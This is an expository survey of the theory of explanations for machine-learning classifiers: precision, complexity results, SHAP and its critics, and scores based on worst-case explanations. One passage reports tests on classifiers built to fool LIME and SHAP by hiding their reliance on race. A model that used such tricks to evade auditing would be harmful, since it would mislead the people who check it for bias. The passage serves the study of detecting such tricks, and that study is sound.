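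Adversaries choose their inputs and have no reason to follow the patterns in past data. A fraudster may submit a combination of answers that no honest applicant has ever given. But even a fraudster cannot submit two age groups through an online form that accepts only one. It therefore makes sense to rely on constraints that the system enforces, but to be much more cautious about patterns that a program has merely found in the data.

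Faults can produce impossible inputs by accident. Suppose that features 4 and 5 come from two sensors and that physics guarantees that feature 5 is on only when feature 4 is. If the first sensor fails and reports 0, the instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) reaches the classifier as (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the prediction changes to "no". An explanation that fixes only features 1 and 3 doesn't warn an engineer of this, while {1, 3, 4} does. If the shorter explanation also states the rule it depends on, the engineer can have the system raise an alarm whenever feature 5 is on without feature 4.

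## Which guarantee is harder to compute?

For linear models, decision trees and neural networks, finding an exact average-case explanation is at least as hard as finding a worst-case one, and often much harder, because computing a precision requires a program to count the counterexamples rather than find just one. If a small error in the precision is acceptable, the program can estimate it from random samples, and the average-case guarantee can then be easier to check.

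### Classes of problems

Computer scientists treat a problem as manageable if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. For example, a program can check a proposed counterexample by running the classifier on it once. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for all the others. The hardness results below assume that no such method exists (P ≠ NP) or make a similar assumption.

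Questions about free features also fall into several other classes.

| Class | Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Does a solution exist? | Does this set of fixed features have a counterexample? |
| coNP | Is there no solution? | Is this set a worst-case explanation? |
| Σ₂ᵖ | Is there a choice that works against every reply? | Is there a worst-case explanation with at most five features? |
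| #P | How many solutions are there? | How many completions keep the prediction? |
| PP | Do solutions make up a large enough share? | Is the precision at least 0.95? |
| NP^PP | Is there a choice that makes this share large enough? | Is there an average-case explanation with at most five features? |

Researchers widely believe that #P is harder than Σ₂ᵖ, according to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020). They also assume that NP^PP is much harder than NP or PP, according to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019). These classes describe a problem's hardest cases, so a solver may still handle typical cases quickly.

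### Checking a given explanation

For models with binary features, Barceló and colleagues compared the difficulty of checking a set of fixed features with that of counting its completions.

| Model | Is the set a worst-case explanation? | How many completions return "yes"? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | #P-complete |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | #P-complete |

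Linear models show most clearly how counting makes the problem harder. To check a worst-case explanation, a program only has to compute the score of the worst completion. An average-case explanation requires it to count the counterexamples, which depend on how the features combine. This is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit.

This difficulty does not arise for decision trees, because every completion ends at exactly one leaf. If the path to a leaf agrees with the fixed features and tests j of the k free features, 2^(k−j) completions reach that leaf. Adding up these numbers for the "yes" leaves gives the count.

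Counting is also easy for a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers. The program takes the free features one at a time and records how many combinations of values give each total. With features 1 and 3 fixed in the five-feature model, the total starts at 5.

| After including | Total 4 | Total 5 | Total 6 | Total 7 | Total 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
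| feature 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| feature 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Seven of the eight combinations reach 5, so the precision is 7/8. With thirty free features and whole-number weights between −10 and 10, there are at most 301 totals, compared with more than a billion completions. When weights have many digits, almost every completion can have its own total, so the method loses its advantage. For a linear model, a program can still approximate the count to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no such approximation is possible for neural networks.

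Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied classifiers built from logical operations, which neural networks can imitate. They point out that checking whether a set's precision reaches the threshold δ is hard only because the true value may be very close to δ. They therefore allow a gap γ. The program must accept a set whose precision is at least δ and reject one whose precision is below δ − γ, but may give either answer in between. With a gap of 0.05, 879 random completions are enough for a right answer at least two times in three, and repeating the test makes mistakes rarer.

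A worst-case check doesn't become easier in this way, because random draws can miss a rare counterexample.

### When fixing a feature lowers the precision

Finding an explanation requires a search as well as a check. The worst-case guarantee is monotone, which helps the search because fixing one more feature never breaks the guarantee. Precision is not monotone and can fall when another feature is fixed. In the five-feature model, it falls from 1/2 with feature 1 fixed to 3/8 with features 1 and 2 fixed. Feature 2 has a positive weight but is 0 in the instance, so fixing it removes the eight completions where it is 1 and adds to the score. The model returns "yes" for five of those eight, compared with three of the eight that remain.

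This undermines the deletion loop, which tests each feature only once. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the loop tests features in the order 4, 2, 5, 1, 3.

| Feature tested | Features still fixed without it | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1/2 | keep |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | free |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 | free |
| 1 | 3, 4 | 1/2 | keep |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 5/8 | keep |

The loop returns {1, 3, 4}, although {1, 3} has a precision of 7/8 and also passes. Feature 4 failed its test because features 2 and 5 were still fixed at unfavourable values. A second pass would free feature 4.

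For other models, even repeated passes can fail. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tree with three binary features that returns "yes" unless exactly two of them are 1. The instance is (1, 1, 1), and the threshold is 5/8. Fixing all three features gives a precision of 1, and fixing one or two gives 1/2. Fixing none gives 5/8, because five of the eight inputs return "yes". Freeing any single feature from the full list lowers the precision below the threshold, so the loop returns all three, even though the empty list meets the threshold.

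To be sure that a list is subset-minimal, a program may therefore have to consider removing many combinations of features. Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can find subset-minimal average-case explanations for all decision trees unless P = NP, even though the precision itself is easy to compute for a tree. Their proof starts from a logical formula with many conditions and builds a tree in which the precision equals the average share of conditions that a random completion satisfies. Freeing a variable makes some conditions more likely to be satisfied and others less likely, and it is NP-hard to decide whether some combination of these changes avoids lowering the average share.

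The proof allows the threshold to vary from problem to problem. Arenas and colleagues leave open whether the task is still hard for a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.95.

### Costs for three kinds of model

The table combines results from Barceló et al., Wäldchen et al., Arenas et al. and Subercaseaux et al. Its entries apply to binary features and equally likely completions.

| Model | Worst-case, subset-minimal | Worst-case, smallest | Average-case, subset-minimal | Average-case, smallest |
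|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial for small whole-number weights | hard in general; polynomial for small whole-number weights |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| Neural network | one coNP-complete check per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | at least NP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

For a linear model, only the exact count is hard to compute. Choosing the features is easy, because a program can rank them by how much they support the prediction. For a decision tree, the count is easy but choosing the features is hard, and for a neural network both are hard.

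Looking for an explanation that is only close to the shortest doesn't make the problem much easier. For their logical classifiers, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find an average-case explanation within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, where d is the number of features and α is any number above 0. A list of all d features is at most d times too long, so the result rules out any guarantee much better than this trivial one. It holds even if the program is allowed a gap in the precision. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Kozachinskiy of a similar result for decision trees.

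Explanations are easier to compute for some trees. Arenas and colleagues show that a deletion loop finds a subset-minimal explanation if changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn a "yes" into a "no". They also give a polynomial-time method for finding the smallest explanation when each part of the tree shares only a few features with the rest.

For other trees, Arenas and colleagues translate the problem into conditions for a solver. With n features, at most k of them fixed, and a tree of size t, the number of conditions grows like nk + t for a worst-case explanation and like n²t + nk for an average-case one. For 100 features, a limit of ten and a tree of size 1,000, that is 2,000 and about ten million conditions, ignoring constant factors. Arenas and colleagues still report that solvers can handle practical cases.

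### Local minimality and a tolerance on the threshold

Izza and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by looking for a locally minimal explanation, which would fail the threshold if any single feature were removed. A program can find one by repeating the deletion loop until a full pass frees no more features. With 30 features, this takes at most 465 tests, compared with 30 for a worst-case explanation. But a locally minimal explanation can be much longer than necessary. In the three-feature example, the full list is locally minimal even though the empty list also meets the threshold.

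Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that this can't happen for linear models with independent features. In the running example, replacing features 3 and 5 with their opposites makes every weight positive, so a linear model behaves like the easier trees described above.

Subercaseaux and colleagues also find smallest explanations for linear models by allowing a tolerance ε on δ. Their algorithm has three steps:

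1. Choose a threshold δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Rank the features by how much they support the prediction.
3. Use binary search to find how many of the top features are needed, estimating each precision from random completions.

The random threshold makes it unlikely that sampling error will change the result. Suppose δ is 0.875 in the five-feature model, which is exactly the precision of features 1 and 3. An estimate of that precision is about as likely to fall just below δ as just above it. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm picks a random threshold between 0.825 and 0.925. At 0.85, {1, 3} is clearly enough, and at 0.90, {1, 3, 4} is clearly needed. Either answer is a smallest explanation for the threshold chosen.

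A bank that must not overstate the precision can raise its target by the tolerance, so that even the lowest threshold the algorithm might choose is high enough.

The running time is polynomial but can be long. For 500 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure rate of about 1 percent, the algorithm requires more than 100 million random completions at each step of the search. Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that this is already a lot of computation.

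The ranking also depends on every feature having the same chance of being 1. If feature 3 of the running example is 0 in 99 percent of inputs, and the other features are fair coin flips, fixing feature 3 gains little. Fixing features 1 and 4 then gives a precision of 0.9925, while fixing features 1 and 3 still gives 0.875. Feature 3 nevertheless still ranks above feature 4.

### Fixed-parameter algorithms

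The running time of a fixed-parameter algorithm can grow faster than polynomially only in one chosen quantity, the parameter. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026), in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, give such algorithms for finding the smallest average-case explanations of decision trees and of two kinds of rule-based classifier. For a tree, the parameter k is the number of leaves in the class with fewer leaves.

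The algorithm only has to count the completions that reach these k leaves, because subtracting that count from the total gives the count for the other class. The path to each leaf requires a given feature to be 0, requires it to be 1, or does not test it. Features that have the same role on every path are interchangeable, so there are at most 3ᵏ groups of interchangeable features. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that some smallest explanation fixes all or none of the relevant features in most groups, so the algorithm can skip explanations that don't have this form.

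The proved running time includes a factor of 4^(3ᵏ), which is 262,144 when k is 2 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ when k is 3. Trying every subset of 30 features would take only about a billion tests, so the bound is mainly of theoretical interest. The bound does show that the number of features alone doesn't make the problem hard. Ordyniak and colleagues ask whether faster versions exist.

If the explanation only needs to be short, a simpler method for trees is to compute the precision of every small set of features. With 30 features, there are 4,526 sets of at most three. The number of sets grows quickly with the size limit, however, and reaches about 79 million for sets of at most five out of 100 features.

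Ordyniak and colleagues also consider explanations that allow a fixed number of counterexamples instead of a share. This restores monotonicity, because fixing another feature can remove counterexamples but never add any. In the running example, {1, 3} has one counterexample among eight completions and {1, 3, 5} has one among four, so the share doubles but the number stays the same. One pass of the deletion loop therefore finds a subset-minimal explanation of this kind. However, a limit of ten counterexamples is lenient for sixteen completions and extremely strict for a billion.

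### Averages over instances

Another way to restore monotonicity is to average over instances as well as completions. If x is a random instance and z a random completion of its fixed features, the condition becomes

E_x[Pr_z[f(z) = f(x) | zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S]] ≥ δ.

E_x is the average over instances. The set S is now the same for every instance, but the features in S take each instance's own values.

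In the five-feature model, adding feature 2 to feature 1 raises this average, even though it lowers the precision for the original instance. Inputs with feature 1 at 0 always get a "no", so their precision is 1 with or without feature 2. The precision for the other sixteen inputs changes as follows.

| Value of feature 2 | Prediction | Inputs | Precision with {1} | Precision with {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
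| 0 | yes | 3 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 0 | no | 5 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| 1 | yes | 5 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| 1 | no | 3 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

Ten inputs gain and six lose, so the average over all 32 rises from 0.750 to 0.766. In general, if a share p of a group's inputs get a "yes", two random members have the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². The graph of this expression curves upward, so splitting a group in two can never lower the average.

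Bassan and colleagues prove that the average is monotone for every distribution, so the deletion loop again finds a subset-minimal set. The loop runs in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If it averages over a fixed dataset, it also runs in polynomial time for any polynomial-time classifier, including a neural network. The corresponding problems for a single instance remain NP-hard.

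The average also helps in finding a smallest set. Bassan and colleagues start with no fixed features and repeatedly fix the feature that raises the average most. When the features are independent and the dataset is fixed, they prove a limit on how much larger the result can be than the smallest set. No such limit exists for single instances unless P = NP.

### A Fourier-based method

A dataset covers only a tiny part of a large feature space. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, November 2026) proposes a method that covers the whole space if the features are independent. The user sets the number of features, k, and the method looks for the set of that size with the highest average precision.

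They write "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1 and express the classifier as a weighted sum of simple patterns, each of which depends on some set of features. This is a Fourier expansion, similar to splitting a sound into pure tones. The squared weights add up to 1. If W(S) is the part of this total that comes from patterns using only features in S, the average precision of S is exactly

(1 + W(S)) / 2.

For feature 1 of the running example, W is 1/2 and the average precision is 0.75. Once a program has the large weights, it can score any set by adding up squares, without running the classifier again.

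The method estimates the combined weight of each family of patterns and discards those with little weight. It then drops features with little influence and tries every set of at most k remaining features. With high probability, the average precision of the result is within a chosen error ε of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, but each additional binary feature in the explanation roughly quadruples the number of times the method runs the classifier.

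Koriche and Bounia compared the Fourier-based method with one that adds the most helpful feature at each step. In one artificial test, a single feature helped on its own, while a group of others helped only when all of them were fixed. The Fourier-based method found the best set in all 40 runs. The step-by-step method usually chose the single feature and stopped, because no other feature helped by itself.

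The two methods differed little in average precision on neural networks trained on nine public datasets with 8 to 20 features. The Fourier-based method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the step-by-step method in 211, but the step-by-step method's average precision was never more than 0.018 below the best. The step-by-step method took a fraction of a second, while the Fourier-based method took between 4 and 41 minutes for five features on the datasets reported in detail.

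The experiments support the method better than its guarantee does. Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35, although no set can have an average precision below 0.5. The best three features for predicting games of tic-tac-toe had an average precision of 0.674, so the guaranteed precision was only 0.324, which even the empty set exceeds. The method also assumes that features are independent, which is a weakness. For COMPAS, the three features chosen include "age over 31" and "age under 25", and the method gives weight to the impossible case in which both are true.

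### What an individual reader loses

An average over instances can hide poor explanations for particular people. In the five-feature model, feature 1 alone has an average precision of 0.75, because its precision is 1 for half of the inputs and 1/2 for the other half. The original instance, (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), is in the half with precision 1/2.

Even with a higher average, precision can still be low for some inputs. Features 1 and 3 have an average precision of 0.89. The input (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) scores exactly 5 and gets a "yes", but the other seven inputs with the same values for features 1 and 3 all get a "no", so its precision is only 1/8. In general, an average precision of 0.95 allows up to a tenth of people to have a precision of 1/2 or less.

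The list may also be longer than a particular person needs. Koriche and Bounia describe an applicant whose income is below a bank's threshold, so income alone accounts for the rejection. Across all applicants, the model's decisions depend on income and debt together, so a list for the whole population would include both. A regulator who wants to know what usually determines the model's decisions may prefer the longer list, but the applicant would learn less about her own case from it.

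### A bound for every instance

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* has a related limitation, because its guarantee applies to randomly drawn instances. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (September 2026), Koriche and colleagues instead prove a pointwise bound, which holds for every instance a user might choose. Their explanations are short lists of weighted features whose sum reproduces the model's output for the instance.

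The bound relates two kinds of error. The fidelity error measures how far the weighted sum is from the model's output on random inputs. The relevance error measures how much the model's output varies among inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance. For a classifier, it is the share of those inputs that get a different class. If the explanation uses k features, then

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error.

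The number σ controls how close the random inputs stay to the instance. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), and the factor in the bound is one divided by the probability that all k features keep theirs. The inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance include all those that agree with it on the k features, so their total probability is at least the probability that all k features keep their values. The error among these inputs is at most the fidelity error divided by their total probability, even if the entire fidelity error comes from them.

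When σ is 0, all inputs are equally likely and the factor for five features is 32. A fidelity error of 0.01 then guarantees only that the relevance error is at most 0.32. When σ is 3, the factor is about 1.28 and the bound falls to 0.013, but each feature of a random input then differs from the instance with a probability of only about 5 percent.

Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error on a random sample instead. They use an exact solver for small and medium problems and a faster approximate method for larger ones. The bound applies to every applicant, but it is more useful for some than for others. If no short weighted sum fits the model well near an applicant, the fidelity error stays high and the bound guarantees little.

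## What changes when free features are averaged inside an importance score?

Many explanations score every feature instead of naming a few and leaving the rest free. A bank might report that income contributed 0.4 to a decision and age 0.1. SHAP scores, the best-known scores of this kind, come from averages over free features, even though the list of scores doesn't mention them. Replacing the averages with a worst-case test can change which features seem to matter.

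### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. It requires a value v(S) for every subgroup S. Members join one at a time, and each receives the change in value that its arrival causes. The changes depend on the order of arrival, so the Shapley value averages them over all possible orders.

For a classifier, the members are features, and a feature joins when a program fixes it at the instance's value. With n features, the score of feature i is

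φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Five features have 120 orders, and a given pair comes just before a given third feature in 2! × 2! = 4 of them, so the factor is 1/30.

When every feature is fixed, v(S) is the model's output for the instance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that each method has to define v(S) for smaller sets. This is the same choice about free features that separates worst-case from average-case explanations.

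### Averages, baselines and guarantees

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give its value for a set of fixed features as the expected output over the completions:

v(S) = E[f(z) | zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S].

If the classifier outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the prediction is "yes", this value equals the precision of S. SHAP scores therefore measure how precision changes, on average, as more features are fixed.

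In the five-feature model with equally likely completions, the instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a value of 1/4 with no features fixed and 1 with all of them fixed. The table shows how much each feature adds to the value in two of the 120 orders in which the features can be fixed, and the average amount it adds over all 120.

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
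| 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 1/8 | −1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/16 |
| average of all orders | 0.344 | −0.057 | 0.318 | 0.203 | −0.057 |

Every row adds up to 0.75, the difference between 1 and 1/4. Features 2 and 5 get negative scores because fixing them at their unfavourable values can lower the precision.

Suppose instead that a set is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The value rises from 0 to 1 when the last of features 1, 3 and 4 is added to the set. Each of the three is last in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3, and features 2 and 5 score 0. No score can be negative under this rule, because fixing another feature never breaks a guarantee.

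Programs also commonly average the model's numerical score instead of its class. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's contribution is then its weight times the feature's value minus its average value, where the average is 1/2 here and the subtraction is done first. Another common choice is to set the free features to a fixed baseline, such as 0, instead of averaging over them.

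| Value of a set | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average class | 0.344 | −0.057 | 0.318 | 0.203 | −0.057 | 0.75 |
| average score | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 4 |
| class with free features at 0 | 0.833 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | −0.167 | 1 |
| 1 if guaranteed, otherwise 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 1 |

With the baseline, feature 3 gets an importance score of 0 even though changing it alone flips the prediction. Its value in the instance is 0, the same as in the baseline, so fixing it makes no difference.

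The scores also depend on the distribution used to average the free features. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" exactly when feature 4 is on, feature 5 can be on only when feature 4 is, and the three possible inputs are equally likely. Both features are on in the instance being explained. Under the conditional expectation, each feature scores 1/6, although the classifier does not use feature 5. If a program draws the free features independently, feature 4 scores 1/3 and feature 5 scores 0, but some of the draws are impossible inputs.

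### The dispute over irrelevant features

Researchers who work on logic-based explanations call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal worst-case explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Features 2 and 5 are irrelevant to the "yes" prediction for (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), yet SHAP gives them nonzero scores. In a series of papers since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued that such scores mislead people about which features matter.

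Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four binary features. Their decision tree returns 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. For the instance with every feature at 0, it predicts 0. While features 2, 3 and 4 stay at 0, feature 1 can't change the prediction, so the only subset-minimal worst-case explanation is {2, 3, 4}. But feature 1 has a SHAP score of 0.172, and the other three have −0.120 each. Ranking the features by the size of their scores would put the only irrelevant feature first.

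The tree returns 1 for three of its sixteen inputs, and feature 1 is 0 in all three. Fixing feature 1 at 0 therefore doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The positive score means that this value makes an output of 1 more likely on average, even though it makes no difference once the other features are fixed.

To measure how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang computed exact scores for all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four binary features, using each of the 16 inputs as the instance. They report the share of classifiers with a problem on at least one instance. The share of instances affected is at most their counts of problems divided by the 1,048,544 combinations of classifier and instance.

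| Problem | Classifiers affected | Instances affected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 10% |
| the same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| a relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| an irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% | 0.16% |

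The percentages for classifiers are high partly because a classifier is counted if even one of its sixteen instances is bad. A wrong feature rarely ranks first. Most of these classifiers are arbitrary tables that nobody would train, so the figures provide little evidence about models in use.

Huang and Marques-Silva also tested two published decision trees on every possible input. An irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for 151 of the 768 inputs to a tree that diagnoses meningitis, and for 82 of the 486 inputs to a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. For classifiers built from five small public datasets, this happened in 11.5 to 33.3 percent of the instances tested. The problem is therefore at least as common in these more realistic models as in the arbitrary tables.

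One published example depends on how the classifier labels its classes. In the *Communications of the ACM* version of *Explainability is Not a Game*, a college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student does. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts four or seven if they study arts and none otherwise. An honours student in the sciences gets a prediction of 1 because of honours status alone. Létoffé and colleagues calculate that honours status scores 0, an urban home scores 0.083 and the field of study scores −0.5.

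These scores treat the classes as quantities, so a prediction of seven affects the average far more than a prediction of none. If the output is instead 1 for the class "one activity" and 0 for any other class, honours status scores 1/2 and the other two features score 0. This removes the problem here, but not in the four-feature tree, because that tree's output is already 0 or 1.

### Does SHAP claim to identify sufficient features?

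One could reply that SHAP measures each feature's contribution to an expected output and was never meant to identify features that are sufficient for a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva discuss a version of this reply, that the two approaches may be "different and unrelated measures of feature importance", among possible criticisms of their work. Some of those criticisms came from comments on their earlier papers, but they don't name anyone who made this one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) discloses that the NeurIPS conference did not accept it and recommends that readers look at the public reviews.

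*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) answers that supporters of Shapley values promised more than a contribution to an average. It quotes a 2010 paper in which Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Whether that is true depends on what "influence" means. The Shapley value is 0 for any feature that never changes v(S). If the program draws features independently, this includes every feature that the classifier ignores. In the five-feature model, feature 2 can't change this prediction while features 1, 3 and 4 stay fixed, but it affects the class of other inputs, so the classifier doesn't ignore it.

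A case from the meningitis tree shows what each treatment of free features gets right. A patient is over five, lives in a rural area, isn't vomiting and has no petechiae, which are small spots caused by bleeding under the skin. The tree predicts the disease. The patient's age together with either the area or the absence of vomiting guarantees this prediction, so petechiae are irrelevant. Their absence nevertheless scores −0.143, while the area and the absence of vomiting score only 0.045 each. A doctor can correctly learn from this score that the absence of petechiae usually counts against the disease in this tree. But a doctor rechecking the findings in case an error produced the diagnosis would be wrong to start with the petechiae.

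The reply therefore successfully defends the mathematics, but it doesn't justify reading a SHAP ranking as a list of the features that a prediction depends on. Marques-Silva and Huang go too far when they call Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", but their later work is more specific. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues attribute the main problem to the choice of v(S) rather than to the use of Shapley values as such, and they replace SHAP's average with a function based on worst-case explanations.

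All these examples use exact scores, but SHAP programs usually estimate them. Marques-Silva and Huang report that their experiments suggest little or no correlation between the estimates and the exact scores. Users may therefore face estimation errors as well as the problem of interpretation.

### Scores from lists of worst-case explanations

Another approach is to compute all the subset-minimal worst-case explanations of a prediction and combine them into scores. Biradar and colleagues study three ways to do this:

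- The Holler–Packel index counts the explanations that contain the feature.
- The Deegan–Packel index also counts them, but an explanation with k features adds only 1/k.
- The Responsibility index is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature.

All three importance scores are 0 for irrelevant features. Two are named after measures of voting power, and the third comes from a measure of causal responsibility.

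Biradar and colleagues prove that scores of this kind can't always add up to 1 while meeting three other conditions. Irrelevant features must score 0, the numbering of the features must not matter, and a feature's score must depend only on the explanations that contain it. For example, if {1} is a model's only explanation, feature 1 must score 1. In another model where {1} and {2} are the only explanations, feature 1 still belongs only to {1}, so it must still score 1. Feature 2 must also score 1, so the total is 2. The Shapley value with the worst-case test avoids this by giving each feature 1/2, which halves feature 1's score because of an explanation that doesn't contain it.

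Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on classifiers designed to deceive LIME and SHAP. Each classifier uses a sensitive feature, such as race, to classify inputs that look realistic, and uses unrelated features to classify the rest. LIME and SHAP run the classifier on many unrealistic samples, so the unrelated features can hide the sensitive feature's role.

On the COMPAS criminal-justice data with two unrelated features, LIME never ranked race among the top three features in the attack designed for LIME. In the attack designed for SHAP, SHAP ranked race first for 41.6 percent of test cases. The three indices ranked race first for 84.5 to 94.6 percent of cases across the two attacks. The Responsibility index ranked race first most often, but it allows ties and also ranked each unrelated feature first in about 60 percent of cases.

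Computing the indices normally requires a complete list of explanations, but the thousand-feature model has more than 10²⁴⁰ explanations of 251 features each, too many to list. The model's symmetry makes the scores easy to work out without a list, and they show how much information each index discards. Feature 1 is in every explanation and each other feature is in about a quarter of them, so the first two indices make feature 1 only four times as important as any other. The Responsibility index gives all thousand features the same score, 1/251. By contrast, the Shapley value with the worst-case test gives feature 1 0.75 and each other feature about 0.00025. SHAP with fair coin flips gives feature 1 almost exactly 0.5 and the others almost nothing.

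### Partial credit for ruling out counterexamples

A worst-case test assigns 0 to any set of fixed features that has even one counterexample. In the five-feature model, {1, 3} has one counterexample among eight completions and {2, 5} has seven, so both get 0. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, propose scores called AxFi that give such sets partial credit.

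AxFi starts from the contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of features that can flip the prediction. For each one, Y, the program finds a weight w, the number of counterexamples that change exactly the features in Y. Fixing any feature in Y rules out all of these, so the features in Y share the weight equally. With n contrastive explanations, the score is

AxFiᵢ = (1/n) × Σ w(Y) / |Y|,

where the sum covers every Y that contains feature i. This is the Shapley version. A second version, based on another measure of voting power called the Banzhaf index, replaces |Y| with 2^(|Y|−1).

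For (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the contrastive explanations are {1}, {3} and {4}, with one counterexample each. The set {1, 3} now has value 2/3 instead of 0, but the final scores are again 1/3 for features 1, 3 and 4 and 0 for the others.

The instance (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) separates the methods better, because it has four worst-case explanations: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. Its contrastive explanations are {1}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {3, 5} and {2, 4, 5}. Features 2, 4 and 5 have equal scores under every method, so they share a column.

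| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 3 | Features 2, 4 and 5, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, average class | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.057 |
| Shapley value with worst-case test | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Holler–Packel | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1.25 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Responsibility | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| AxFi, number of counterexamples | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.167 |
| AxFi, share of counterexamples | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.033 |

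For this instance, SHAP ranks the features in the same order as the worst-case Shapley value. AxFi as defined ranks feature 3 first, even though only feature 1 can flip the prediction by itself. Huang and colleagues' software uses a different weight, the share of counterexamples among the inputs that Y's features can produce. This puts feature 1 back in first place, so the ranking depends on a choice of weight that a reader of the scores would not see.

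AxFi also ignores every counterexample that changes more features than necessary. For (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), 24 of the 32 possible inputs are counterexamples, but only three affect the scores.

AxFi is fast to compute for decision trees, where a program can count counterexamples exactly. For boosted trees trained on a dataset of vehicles, computing AxFi took several hundred thousand times as long as SHAP on average, partly because there were so many contrastive explanations. For boosted trees and logistic regression, Huang and colleagues estimated each weight from 5,000 random samples. These samples can miss rare counterexamples, so a relevant feature could receive a score of zero.

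Huang and colleagues also compared rankings on data about released prisoners. For one person, AxFi, the Deegan–Packel index and SHAP ranked the same four features highest, but not in the same order. Across everyone tested, the rankings from AxFi and the Deegan–Packel index often differed, although both methods are based on worst-case guarantees and give zero to the same irrelevant features when computed exactly.
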